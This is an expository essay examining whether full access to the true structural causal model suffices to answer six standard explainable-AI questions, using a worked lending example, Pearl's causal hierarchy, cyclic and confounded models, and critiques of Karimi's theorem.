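# Is the true structural causal model enough to answer the standard questions of explainable AI?

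## Structural causal models, the six questions and the claim

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It usually studies a predictor, a trained model f that takes an input (say, a loan application) and returns an output (approve or refuse). Institutions use predictors to help decide on bail, credit and medication, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) note in *Algorithmic Recourse*. The people affected want to know why they got a particular output and how they could get a different one.

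Explainable AI (XAI) has many methods but little agreement about what a correct explanation would be. Amir-Hossein Karimi, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, describes a literature so crowded that researchers now write surveys of its surveys, with conflicting metrics and well-known methods that fail basic sanity checks. Many researchers blame a missing ground truth, since nobody has the right explanation to compare a method's output with. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) replies that the ground truth exists and is the causal model of the system in question. That model is definite, though it may be very hard to obtain. He supports this with a theorem that anyone with full access to the true structural causal model can answer six standard XAI questions.

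We can test that claim without first finding the true model, which is hard. Suppose we are given the model, complete and correct. We can then check which of the six questions it lets us answer and what else we need.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, or SCM, states how each variable in a system gets its value from other variables and from outside factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things, M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩, and Karimi uses the same definition:

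- U is a set of exogenous variables, outside factors whose values the model takes as given.
- V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model itself produces.
- F is a set of equations, one for each endogenous variable. Each has the form V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i stands for the "parents" of V_i, the endogenous variables that feed directly into it, and U_i for the exogenous ones that do.
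- P(U) is a joint probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The equations are deterministic, so all randomness in the system comes from P(U). Once the exogenous variables have values, the equations determine the rest. This requires that the equations not be circular, as they would be if income depended on savings and savings on the same income. In an acyclic model, one can order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones, then solve the equations in that order.

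In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) compare the equals sign in a structural equation to an assignment in a programming language, in that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and the equation cannot be reversed. They also treat each equation as a distinct mechanism, which an outside action can alter without changing the others. Ordinary systems of algebraic equations lack both of these features, which causal reasoning requires.

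A context is a full setting of the exogenous variables, U = u. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a context as a "possible world" of the model. For most purposes, one can think of it as an individual case. Bareinboim and colleagues have in mind a patient, a student or a customer, with everything about that person that the model leaves outside its equations.

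### A lending example

A small example will serve for all six questions. A lender receives applications from people who either have a university degree (E = 1) or do not (E = 0), and who have either a high income (I = 1) or a low one (I = 0). The equations are:

E = U_E, with P(U_E = 1) = 0.5

I = E XOR U_I, with P(U_I = 1) = 0.2, independent of U_E

Y = I

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. So when U_I = 0, which holds for four people in five, only graduates earn well. When U_I = 1, only non-graduates do. An example would be a school-leaver who goes straight into a thriving family business and would have missed the chance by going to university. The last equation is the predictor, where Y = 1 means approval. An application lists both degree and income, but the predictor uses only income.

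Two exogenous variables with two values each make four contexts, and the whole example fits in a table.

| U_E | U_I | Probability | Degree E | High income I | Decision Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |

These numbers are useful because readers can check every answer by hand, and because a degree helps some applicants and hurts others, so a statement about applicants in general can be false of a particular one. They should not be taken as a theory of the labour market.

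The equations for E and I belong to the world SCM, which models the process that produces the applicants. The equation for Y belongs to the predictor SCM, which models the predictor's computation from input to output and here is a single line. For a neural network, Karimi treats the layers and outputs as endogenous variables and the properties of the particular input as exogenous, along with any outside randomness such as dropout masks (which switch off parts of the network at random). Together, the equations form a joint SCM, in which a change in someone's education can affect the lender's decision through income.

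The division matters because the two parts can differ. A predictor may have learned a correlation that reflects no mechanism in the world, and a faithful account of the predictor must include that spurious link. For this reason, *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) uses two causal graphs, one for the process that generates the data and one for what the model has learned, and treats a mismatch between them as a finding about the model.

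It also matters for anyone who wants advice. In a loan example from Karimi and colleagues, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The predictor approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. Advice based on the predictor alone would be to reach a salary of $100,000. But people in the example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach the threshold. The $15,000 difference comes entirely from the savings equation in the world SCM, since the predictor is the same in both calculations.

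### Three kinds of query

A query is a question written in the model's notation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged queries in a hierarchy of three kinds, which he ties to seeing, doing and imagining in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

**Observational queries** concern the distribution of the variables when nobody intervenes. We answer them by adding up the probabilities of the contexts in which the event occurs. High income occurs in the second and third rows of the table, so P(I = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Among people with high incomes, the share with a degree is P(E = 1 | I = 1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

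**Interventional queries** concern what would happen if someone set a variable to a given value. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose a benefactor gives every applicant a high income, do(I = 1). The equation E = U_E is unchanged, so P(E = 1 | do(I = 1)) = 0.5. The extra income doesn't affect whether an applicant already has a degree, whereas learning that someone has a high income raises the probability that they have a degree to 0.8.

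For education, the two kinds of query give the same answer. The approval rate among graduates is P(Y = 1 | E = 1) = 0.8, and the rate if everyone received a degree would also be P(Y = 1 | do(E = 1)) = 0.8, because no outside factor influences both education and income. When such a factor exists, the two queries can give opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an SCM in which doctors tend to give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among those who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not take it. But if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would. The drug is associated with survival because doctors so often give it to people who were likely to live anyway.

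**Counterfactual queries** ask what would have happened under an intervention in a case that has already happened. Y_{X=x}(u) is the value of Y found by solving the altered equations with the exogenous variables still at u, which keeps the case the same. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, describe interventional queries as typically looking forward and counterfactual ones as looking back.

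The calculation takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a lender refused an applicant with no degree and a low income, and we want to know whether a degree would have changed the decision.

1. Abduction: work out the context from the facts. E = 0 gives U_E = 0, and I = 0 together with E = 0 gives U_I = 0.
2. Action: replace the equation for E by E = 1.
3. Prediction: solve again with the old U_I. Now I = 1 XOR 0 = 1, so Y = 1.

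So Y_{E=1}(u) = 1, and this applicant would have got the loan.

In the lending example, we can always tell the context from the application form. Often, though, the facts fit several contexts, and then the answer is a probability. In the drug example, we can ask what share of the patients who didn't take the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. Several contexts fit those facts, and weighting them by P(U) gives about 2 per cent. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that no experiment could measure that figure, because we cannot revive the patients and treat them differently.

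*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) distinguishes observational, interventional and counterfactual queries by the equations that the exogenous values pass through. To answer an observational query, one passes the values through the original equations, and for an interventional query, through the altered ones. For a counterfactual query, one passes the same values through several versions of the equations and compares the results.

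### The six questions

Karimi sorts XAI methods into three groups by what they try to explain, with two questions in each group. He then assigns one kind of query to each group.

| | The question in plain words | Group | Kind of query | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | What explains the distribution of the data? | Data ("What?") | Observational | Why do most high earners in the files have degrees? |
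| Q2 | What underlying factors generate the data? | Data ("What?") | Observational | What lies behind the degrees and incomes on file? |
| Q3 | How does the predictor turn inputs into outputs? | Model ("How?") | Interventional | What does a change in income, or in education, do to the decision? |
| Q4 | How do the predictor's internal mechanisms work? | Model ("How?") | Interventional | What steps lead from the application to the approval? |
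| Q5 | Why did the predictor make this decision on this input? | Decision ("Why (not)?") | Counterfactual | Why did the lender refuse this applicant? |
| Q6 | Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Decision ("Why (not)?") | Counterfactual | Would a degree have changed the refusal, and why? |

Each group of questions already has its own tools. For the data questions, researchers use clustering to find natural groups of records, and generative models, which are trained to reproduce the whole distribution. The best-known XAI methods address the model questions. SHAP and LIME score each input feature's contribution to the output, and saliency maps mark the parts of an image that influence the output. Karimi also places mechanistic interpretability here, the attempt to trace a neural network's computation component by component, and counts it as successful causal discovery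 on the network's own computation graph. For the decision questions, a common method is the counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that would flip the output.

Karimi sorts people's questions among the six by the target of the inquiry. He assigns "Why are most successful applicants male?" to Q1 and Q2, as a question about the world's SCM. Questions about architecture or feature weights go to Q3 and Q4, which concern the model's SCM, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" goes to Q5 and Q6. The rule is sensible but slightly imprecise. Who succeeds depends on both the lender's predictor and the population that applies, so the question about successful applicants needs both halves of a joint SCM, the world's and the model's.

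### The theorem

In Definition 4.1, Karimi defines a good answer to any of the six questions as one that is "accurate and complete", meaning that it exactly matches what the true SCM predicts for that query. For Q1 and Q2, this means that the distribution of the observed variables and the factors that generate them must match those in the SCM. For Q3 and Q4, the effects of manipulating inputs, or the results of tracing internal mechanisms, must reflect the SCM's causal structure. For Q5 and Q6, the counterfactual outcome Y_{X=x'}(u) must equal the one the SCM yields for the same u.

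The SCM gives P(Y = 1 | do(E = 1)) = 0.8, which means that 80 per cent of applicants would be approved if every applicant were given a degree. By this standard, an answer of 80 per cent is accurate and an answer of 75 per cent is not, even if 75 is close enough for all the lender's purposes.

According to Theorem 4.2, full access to M, the unique true SCM of the data-generating process, is enough to give accurate and complete answers to Q1 through Q6. The theorem relies on what Karimi calls standard assumptions: M is acyclic, its exogenous variables are well defined, and it has no unmeasured confounders (hidden common causes of two or more variables). The proof derives the answers one at a time from the equations and P(U). Conversely, according to a companion theorem, nothing less than the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions.

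The only SCM in the theorem is that of the data-generating process, but four of the six questions concern the predictor. In the proof, however, Karimi treats the AI model's inputs, hidden layers and outputs as endogenous variables of M. The theorem is therefore most plausible if M is read as a joint SCM that contains the equations of both the world and the predictor. In the lending example, M would then contain all three equations and both probabilities.

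Karimi does not assume that anyone will have such a model in practice. He calls the result a "normative ideal" and compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor possible in principle for a given problem. Statisticians almost never have that classifier, but they can understand their actual methods as approximations of it. The true SCM is meant to serve XAI researchers in the same way, as the ideal that explanation methods approximate and a standard for measuring progress.

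### Two senses of "sufficient"

The word "sufficient" can carry two quite different claims here, and it is easy to prove one and believe the other.

One claim is about formal queries. An SCM determines the answer to a query if the query has exactly one answer given the SCM. For example, the lending model determines that P(E = 1 | do(I = 1)) is 0.5, whether or not anyone wants to know this or can use it. Theorem 4.2 is a claim of this kind because Definition 4.1 measures answers against the SCM's own predictions.

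The other claim is that the SCM can give people the answers they want when they ask questions in ordinary words, for their own reasons. This requires more than a determinate value. Somebody must first turn the question into a query, and "Why did you refuse me?" doesn't specify which variables matter or what to compare the refusal with. The person must also be able to understand the answer and not already know it.

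Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, build this dependence on the asker into their definition of explanation. They borrow an example from Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing, and someone asks why he fell ill. If the asker knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but not where Johansson worked, the explanation is his job. If the asker knows about the job but not about asbestos, the explanation is the causal link. The SCM and the context are the same for both askers. A complete printout of the model would contain both explanations but would not show which one to give.

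Karimi accepts a version of this point. He writes that even with a perfect SCM of low-level features such as pixels, explanations would be unhelpful until someone translated them into higher-level terms that match how people think. The worry also applies beyond causal methods. The 2025 position paper *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* argues that research on explanation algorithms barely discusses how their outputs relate to people's intuitive questions about the world.

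Theorem 4.2 can be true even though, as a sceptic might point out, a list of equations explains nothing to a refused applicant. Proving the theorem therefore doesn't show that the applicant will get an explanation. For each of the six questions, we have to ask separately whether the SCM determines the formal answer and whether that answer is what the person wanted.

The following sections are in the order in which someone with the SCM would work. That person would first check that the model determines an answer to every query, then turn to the data, the predictor and the single decision, and finally consider how much computation the answers take and try to communicate them to someone.

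## Checking that the model fixes every answer

Before using an SCM, we should check that it gives exactly one answer to every query. The proof also shows which assumptions in Karimi's theorem are needed. To keep the formulas simple, we assume there are finitely many contexts, as in the lending example. With continuous variables, integrals replace the sums.

### From equations to answers

In an acyclic model, we can solve the equations one at a time, taking each variable after its parents. The context u alone fixes the first variable. Each later variable depends at most on u and the variables before it, so it too has only one possible value. Each context therefore produces exactly one setting of the endogenous variables, g(u). Often more than one order works, and *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that they all give the same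 g. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends the result to infinitely many variables, provided that each has finitely many parents and that every chain of influence, followed backwards, ends.

The observational distribution follows by adding up probabilities:

P(V = v) = the sum of P(u) over all contexts u with g(u) = v

An intervention do(X = x) removes the arrows into X and adds none, so it cannot create a cycle. The altered model is therefore acyclic too, and it has its own solution g_x(u) in every context. The probabilities of the contexts stay as they were:

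P(V = v | do(X = x)) = the sum of P(u) over all contexts u with g_x(u) = v

A counterfactual query uses both solutions at once. The evidence e concerns what actually happened, so we compare it with g(u). The outcome concerns what would have happened, so we read it from g_x(u):

P(Y_{X=x} = y | e) = P(contexts where g(u) fits e and g_x(u) has Y = y) / P(contexts where g(u) fits e)

Suppose we know only that the lender refused someone, and we want the probability that this person would have been approved with a degree. Two contexts fit the evidence: a non-graduate with U_I = 0 (probability 0.4) and a graduate with U_I = 1 (probability 0.1). With a degree, the non-graduate would have had a high income and got the loan. The graduate already has a degree and would still have been refused. The answer is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

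The same method works for any number of interventions on the same case. Ibeling and Icard give an example with two fair coins, U_1 and U_2. The first sets X, and Y equals U_2 if X = 1 and the opposite of U_2 if X = 0. An experimenter who forced X to 1 in one group and to 0 in another would find Y = 1 half the time in both groups, and would see no effect. Yet in every case, switching X would switch Y. The probability that Y would be 1 with X = 1 and 0 with X = 0 is 1/2, whereas multiplying the two experimental results would give 1/4. Someone with the SCM can calculate the correct probability because the SCM includes the equation for Y.

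The model therefore determines exactly one answer to any observational, interventional or counterfactual query written in its variables, unless the query conditions on evidence of probability zero.

### Equations that run in a circle

The proof uses acyclicity only to show that each context has exactly one solution. Without it, a context can have several solutions or none. Let X and Y take the values 0 and 1, with the equations X = Y and Y = X. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are solutions, and the model doesn't determine which one holds, so P(X = 1) could be any number from 0 to 1. If the second equation is instead Y = 1 − X, then X must equal 1 − X, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so the model has no solution and no observational distribution.

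Some circular dependencies are harmless, though. Suppose a household earns $50,000 plus 5 per cent interest on its savings, and saves 30 per cent of its income. Then income = $50,000 + 0.05 × savings and savings = 0.3 × income. Each quantity depends on the other, but only one pair of values satisfies both equations, an income of about $50,761 and savings of about $15,228.

Bongers and colleagues call a model uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution in every context, apart from contexts with a total probability of zero. Every acyclic model meets this condition, and so do some cyclic ones, such as the household. It is enough for observational queries. It isn't enough for interventional ones, because an intervention can destroy it. They give an example with three real-valued variables:

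A = B + U_A

B = A + C + U_B

C = −A + U_C

Substituting the third equation into the second gives B = U_B + U_C, and then A = U_A + U_B + U_C, so the model has one solution in every context. But under do(C = 1), the first two equations become A = B + U_A and B = A + 1 + U_B, which can both hold only if U_A + U_B = −1. If the exogenous variables are independent and normally distributed, this has probability zero, so the model almost surely has no solution after the intervention. Also setting B to 1 would restore one.

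The theorem therefore needs a condition that still holds after interventions. Bongers and colleagues show that it is enough for the model to be uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. This means that for any group of variables, if all the others are held at any values, the group's equations have exactly one solution. An intervention holds some variables at chosen values, so the condition covers every model that an intervention can produce. The three-variable example fails because, with C held at 1, the equations for A and B have no solution. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls models that meet this condition "simple".

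So Karimi could replace acyclicity with simplicity and still get an answer to every formal query. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly assumes a unique solution in every context and mentions acyclicity as one way to guarantee it. But Bongers and colleagues warn that in some cyclic models the arrows we draw from the equations no longer match the causal relations, which makes it harder to explain a result by tracing a path through the graph. Most predictors don't have this problem, because a standard feed-forward network computes its layers in order. Cycles are more likely to come from the world SCM.

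### Hidden common causes

Karimi also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. Our proof does not use this assumption. It adds up the probabilities of contexts, which works whether or not the exogenous variables are independent. Ibeling and Icard allow any probability distribution over the contexts, and *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) explicitly does not assume independence.

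In the lending example, suppose that family businesses influence both education and income. People who can earn well by joining the family firm, but would lose that chance by studying, never go to university. This changes the joint distribution of U_E and U_I, but not the equations or the separate probabilities of U_E = 1 (0.5) and U_I = 1 (0.2).

| U_E | U_I | Probability if independent | Probability with family businesses | Degree E | Decision Y |
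|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |

Now the lender approves every graduate, so P(Y = 1 | E = 1) = 1. But if everyone received a degree, those with U_I = 1 would have low incomes, so P(Y = 1 | do(E = 1)) = 0.8. Chen and colleagues define confounding bias as a gap of this kind, where the outcome does not affect the other variable, but observing that variable's value gives a different distribution for the outcome than setting it does. The SCM determines both probabilities despite this bias.

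The assumption of no confounding matters to someone who has the lender's files but not the SCM. It lets that person use the approval rate among graduates as the effect of giving everyone a degree. In the family-business version, this would give 100 per cent instead of 80. *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (2025) distinguishes fully specified models, which include the distributions of the exogenous variables, from partially specified ones, which leave them out. "Full access" in Karimi's theorem must mean a fully specified model. A hidden common cause is then either already represented in P(U) or missing from the model, in which case the model isn't the true SCM.

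It would be a mistake to insist that exogenous variables be independent, because they can be dependent without any common cause. Chen and colleagues describe a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter motor works. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery and, independently, one in ten has a broken starter. If every battery were charged, 90 per cent of all cars would start, but only 47 per cent of those at the garage would (0.09 / 0.19), because the rest have broken starters. The two faults are dependent in this group, since a car with a charged battery must have a broken starter. An SCM for the garage's cars can represent this with a joint distribution in which the faults depend on each other, and it will then predict the effects of repairs correctly. Loan applicants are also a selected group, so we should expect the same kind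 of dependence in a lender's files.

### Impossible evidence and impossible actions

The formula for counterfactuals divides by the probability of the evidence, which may be zero. In the family-business version, no graduate is ever refused, so the formula gives 0 / 0 for the share of refused graduates who would have been approved without a degree. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that the event they condition on has positive probability.

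Sometimes we can answer anyway, because the facts fit exactly one context. A refused graduate has E = 1 and I = 0, so the equations require U_E = 1 and U_I = 1. We don't need the probability of this context because there are no others to average over. Without the degree, income would have been 0 XOR 1 = 1, and the lender would have approved the loan. But if such a person turned up, we should doubt the model first, since it assigns that event probability zero.

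Any exact value of a continuous variable, such as an income of $75,312.46, has probability zero, so the usual solution is to work with probability densities. Bongers and colleagues borrow an example from Dawid in which each patient has one outcome without treatment and another with it, both following a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ. If an untreated patient scores exactly 2, their score with treatment would have followed a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The mean is 1.8 if ρ is 0.9 and −1.8 if ρ is −0.9. No trial can reveal ρ, just as no trial could supply the missing figure in the earlier drug example, but ρ is part of P(U), so anyone with the full SCM has it.

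Modellers often ignore what happens in contexts of probability zero, which creates a subtler difficulty. Suppose that an exogenous variable e is always 1 or −1. The equations x = e and x = e² + e − 1 then always give the same value, and Bongers and colleagues count the two models as equivalent. At e = 0, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives −1. Whether the true SCM answers a question about e = 0 therefore depends on whether we take its equations literally there. Doing so seems reasonable for a predictor, since we can enter an input that no real applicant would submit and see the output. If the SCM describes the world instead, there would never be a case to check the answer against.

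Interventions raise a different problem, which is that do(X = x) may not correspond to anything a person could do. We can always write it down, and *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) points out that the operation is well defined even if the altered model has no solution. Suppose a model includes household income H, defined as the applicant's income plus the partner's, and the lender looks only at the applicant's income. Under do(H = $100,000), we replace the equation for H and leave both incomes as they are, so the decision doesn't change. That answer is definite, but the action is impossible, because nobody can raise a total without raising one of its parts. If a real applicant asks what a higher household income would do, the answer depends on whose income rises.

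Chen and colleagues deal with this by not assuming that every variable is open to intervention. They suggest keeping a list of the allowed targets alongside the model. This list is extra information because the four components of an SCM don't include it. A determinate answer to a do-query is therefore useful only when someone has checked that the query describes a possible change.

### Which system the model must describe

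The theorem needs a joint SCM because neither the world SCM nor the predictor SCM is enough alone. Suppose a second lender has the same applicants but approves graduates (Y = E) instead of high earners (Y = I). The world SCM is the same for both lenders, but raising an applicant's income changes the decision only at the first, so the world SCM alone can't determine how a predictor behaves.

The predictor SCM alone isn't enough either. It consists of the single line Y = I, with the application form as input. It has no distribution over applicants, so it doesn't determine what share of them the lender approves. It also lacks the link from education to income. If we change only the degree on the refused non-graduate's form, the predictor still outputs a refusal. If the applicant had actually gone to university, their income would have changed too, and the lender would have approved. Both results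 are correct answers to different questions, and only a joint SCM covers both questions.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, build a joint model of this type, which they call an augmented SCM. It has equations for features of the world, such as whether a person is smiling. Another equation turns those features and other factors into an image, and a last one turns the image or the features into a predicted label. The image equation is easy to forget, but it is needed because a predictor receives only a record of a smile or an income. If people misreport their incomes, the joint SCM has to include the misreporting.

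The predictor's equation also has to be the real one, not just one that matches its past outputs. Hwang and colleagues compare two classifiers that judge whether a face is attractive. One responds to the smile, and the other responds to an outside factor that makes the person smile and also affects the image in other ways. In the data the smile and this factor always occur together, so the two classifiers agree on every picture. But if a smiling person whom both label attractive hadn't smiled, the first classifier's label would change, while the second's would stay the same because the outside factor would still be there.

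The two halves can be combined by listing the world's variables first and the predictor's after them. If both halves are acyclic and the predictor's output affects nothing earlier in the list, the joint model is also acyclic, and the proof applies to it unchanged. Decisions do affect the world, which can create a cycle. For example, a loan may raise the borrower's income. Dating the variables usually removes the cycle, because this year's decision affects next year's income, not this year's.

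Karimi's account needs a small repair. He treats the properties of a network's input as exogenous when he introduces the model, but includes the inputs among the endogenous variables in the proof. They must be endogenous for us to intervene on them, because an intervention replaces a variable's equation and exogenous variables have none. We can either give each input an equation that copies its value from outside, X = U_X, or use the world's equations to produce it.

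Even the joint SCM doesn't explain why the predictor learned to behave as it does, which people often want to know. In the lending example, it takes Y = I as given. To explain where that equation came from, we need an SCM of training, in which the predictor's equation is an outcome. Suppose the lender's learning program checks 100 old files and picks whichever field better matches who repaid. Income matches in 90 files and education in 80, so the program picks income. At another branch, income might match in 75 and education in 85, and a program trained there would pick education. From the SCM of training, but not from the finished predictor alone, we could work out that a graduate with a low income would have got the loan if the lender had used the other branch's files.

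Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, model part of this process. They treat hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training) and inputs as causes of both a model's predictions and the saliency-based explanations of them. They intervene on these causes to measure how closely explanations and predictions are related. They find the relationship far from ideal, and worse in models that perform better. "Why did it learn this?" isn't among the six questions, so omitting it doesn't refute the theorem. But someone who asks why a lender's system refused them may well want to know why it learned to do so.

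### Is the theorem true by definition?

A more basic objection is that Definition 4.1 measures answers against the true SCM's own predictions, so the theorem seems to establish only that the true SCM is sufficient to work out what the true SCM predicts. By the same method, one could define a correct weather forecast as one printed in a certain almanac, then prove that the almanac is sufficient for correct forecasts.

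The objection is mostly right but goes slightly too far. The theorem adds to the definition the claim that the SCM predicts exactly one thing for each query. This can be false, as the circular equations show, but it is a standard fact about SCMs and isn't specific to explanation. The theorem is about explanation only because Karimi's definition turns the six questions into formal queries. For Q5, "Why did the predictor make this decision?", the definition requires only the right counterfactual outcome. Someone who thinks a good answer to a why-question requires something else will reject the definition, and the proof gives them no reason to reconsider.

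Karimi anticipates the charge and replies that setting a theoretical upper bound relative to an ideal SCM is "not a tautology, but a necessary formalization". He supports this with his comparison to the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input. In the original lending example, a Bayes optimal classifier using only education would predict high incomes for graduates and low incomes for everyone else. It would be wrong 20 per cent of the time, which is the lowest error rate that any rule based on education alone can achieve.

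The comparison supports part of what Karimi wants. An ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it, because it provides a definite target. If two XAI methods give different answers about the effect of income on a decision, at most one of them matches the joint SCM, so whether either is correct is a question of fact.

But we can define classification error without mentioning the Bayes classifier, so it is a discovery that this classifier makes the fewest errors. Definition 4.1, by contrast, defines a good answer by reference to the SCM itself. To make the cases parallel, Karimi would need a standard for explanations that doesn't mention the SCM, and a proof that the SCM does best by that standard.

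Other researchers have proposed standards of this kind. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. If a good explanation is one that helps people act well, then the claim that the true SCM is enough could be false, because people may fail to understand a correct answer.

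A standard can also conflict with Karimi's. The position paper *XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* criticises popular methods for giving importance to input features that are independent of what the predictor is trying to predict. Suppose a program estimates the weight of some flour by subtracting the weight of the bowl from the weight of the flour and bowl together. The bowl's weight is independent of the flour's, so by this standard it should get no importance. Yet changing the bowl's weight on the input form changes the estimate, and by Definition 4.1 an accurate answer to Q3 has to include that effect. The true SCM contains both facts, but it doesn't determine which of them "importance" should mean.

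Researchers can also use the Bayes classifier to measure progress, because a classifier with 25 per cent errors is closer to the optimum of 20 per cent than one with 40 per cent errors. Definition 4.1 specifies a goal but gives researchers no way to measure how close they are to it, since only an exact match counts. Karimi lists a formal notion of approximate causal explanation among the open research questions at the end of his paper.

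## What data are generated, and by what factors

Q1 is the question of what explains the distribution of the data. In the lending example, each combination of degree and income comes from just one context, so it has the same probability as that context.

| | Low income (refused) | High income (approved) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Degree | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

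As we found earlier, half of all applicants have high incomes, and 80 per cent of those have degrees. The lender approves high earners, so the same figures hold for approvals. Anyone with enough of the lender's files could find these figures without an SCM, but we can use the equations to explain the 80 per cent. High earners are either graduates with U_I = 0, who make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of applicants, or non-graduates with U_I = 1, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Graduates therefore outnumber non-graduates by four to one among those approved.

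The figure depends on the lender's rule, the income equation and the mix of people who apply. We can change any one of them and hold the others fixed. If only 30 per cent of applicants had degrees, approved graduates would make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of applicants and approved non-graduates 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so 63 per cent of those approved would have degrees. If the lender looked at education instead of income, the figure would be 100 per cent. Someone who asks why so many successful applicants are graduates could be asking about any of the three.

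In his proof for Q1, Karimi derives the distribution from the SCM and concludes that this derivation fully explains the distribution. That is reasonable if the explanation includes the steps of the derivation, because the four probabilities alone only describe the data.

### Why Q2 is a causal question

Q2 asks what underlying factors generate the data. Karimi groups it with the observational queries, but the answer to an observational query depends only on the distribution, and many different sets of factors can produce the same distribution. Here are three that produce the table above:

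- Education affects income, as in the original model: E = U_E and I = E XOR U_I.
- Income affects education, perhaps because people who earn well can afford to study: I = U_1 and E = I XOR U_2, with P(U_1 = 1) = 0.5 and P(U_2 = 1) = 0.2.
- Family wealth H affects both: H is 0 or 1 with equal probability, E = H and I = H XOR U_3, with P(U_3 = 1) = 0.2.

The lender could not work out which of these is right from any number of files, even though a free degree would change people's incomes only if the first is right.

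Karimi makes a similar point in arguing that nothing less than the true SCM is enough. He lists three structures that can produce similar associations between X and Y: a common cause of both, a chain from X to Y through a third variable, and a "collider", a third variable that both X and Y affect. But in the collider case, two independent causes become associated only if we select cases by their shared effect, like the battery and starter faults among cars at the garage.

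De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives an example in which patients receive doses between 0 and 10, and their average health rises with the dose up to 7 and then falls. An analyst can estimate from the distribution of doses and health outcomes how the two are associated, but not whether the dose affects health. If the doses were assigned at random, the curve of average health against dose also shows the dose's average effect. Random assignment is a fact about how the data were generated, and the distribution doesn't contain it.

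This matters for the XAI tools that Karimi lists under Q1 and Q2, such as clustering and generative models. A generative model could reproduce the lender's four probabilities perfectly while wrongly treating income as a cause of education, and so misrepresent how the data are generated. Q2 therefore belongs with the causal questions, though the theorem still holds because someone with the SCM has the equations as well as the distribution.

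### Renaming the factors

In Karimi's proof, the underlying factors are the exogenous variables, which are U_E and U_I in the lending example. The SCM determines less about them than one might expect.

Let U′ = 1 − U_I, so that P(U′ = 1) = 0.8. To keep the incomes the same, we change the income equation to "I = 1 if E = U′, and I = 0 otherwise". This is a different SCM, since its income equation and the distribution over its exogenous variables have changed. The next table gives both labels for each context.

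| U_E | U_I | U′ | Probability | Degree E | Income I | Income with a degree | Income without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two models differ only in the second and third columns. In both, 80 per cent of high earners have degrees, and 80 per cent of people would earn well if everyone had a degree. For the refused non-graduate, U_I = 0 in the original model and U′ = 1 in the new one, and in both a degree would have led to approval. Every observational, interventional or counterfactual query about degrees, incomes and decisions has the same answer in both models.

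Described in words, though, U_I and U′ suggest different factors. We might describe U_I by saying that one applicant in five has something unusual, such as a family business, that makes a degree harmful, and U′ by saying that four in five have something ordinary that makes a degree helpful. The SCM gives no reason to prefer either description.

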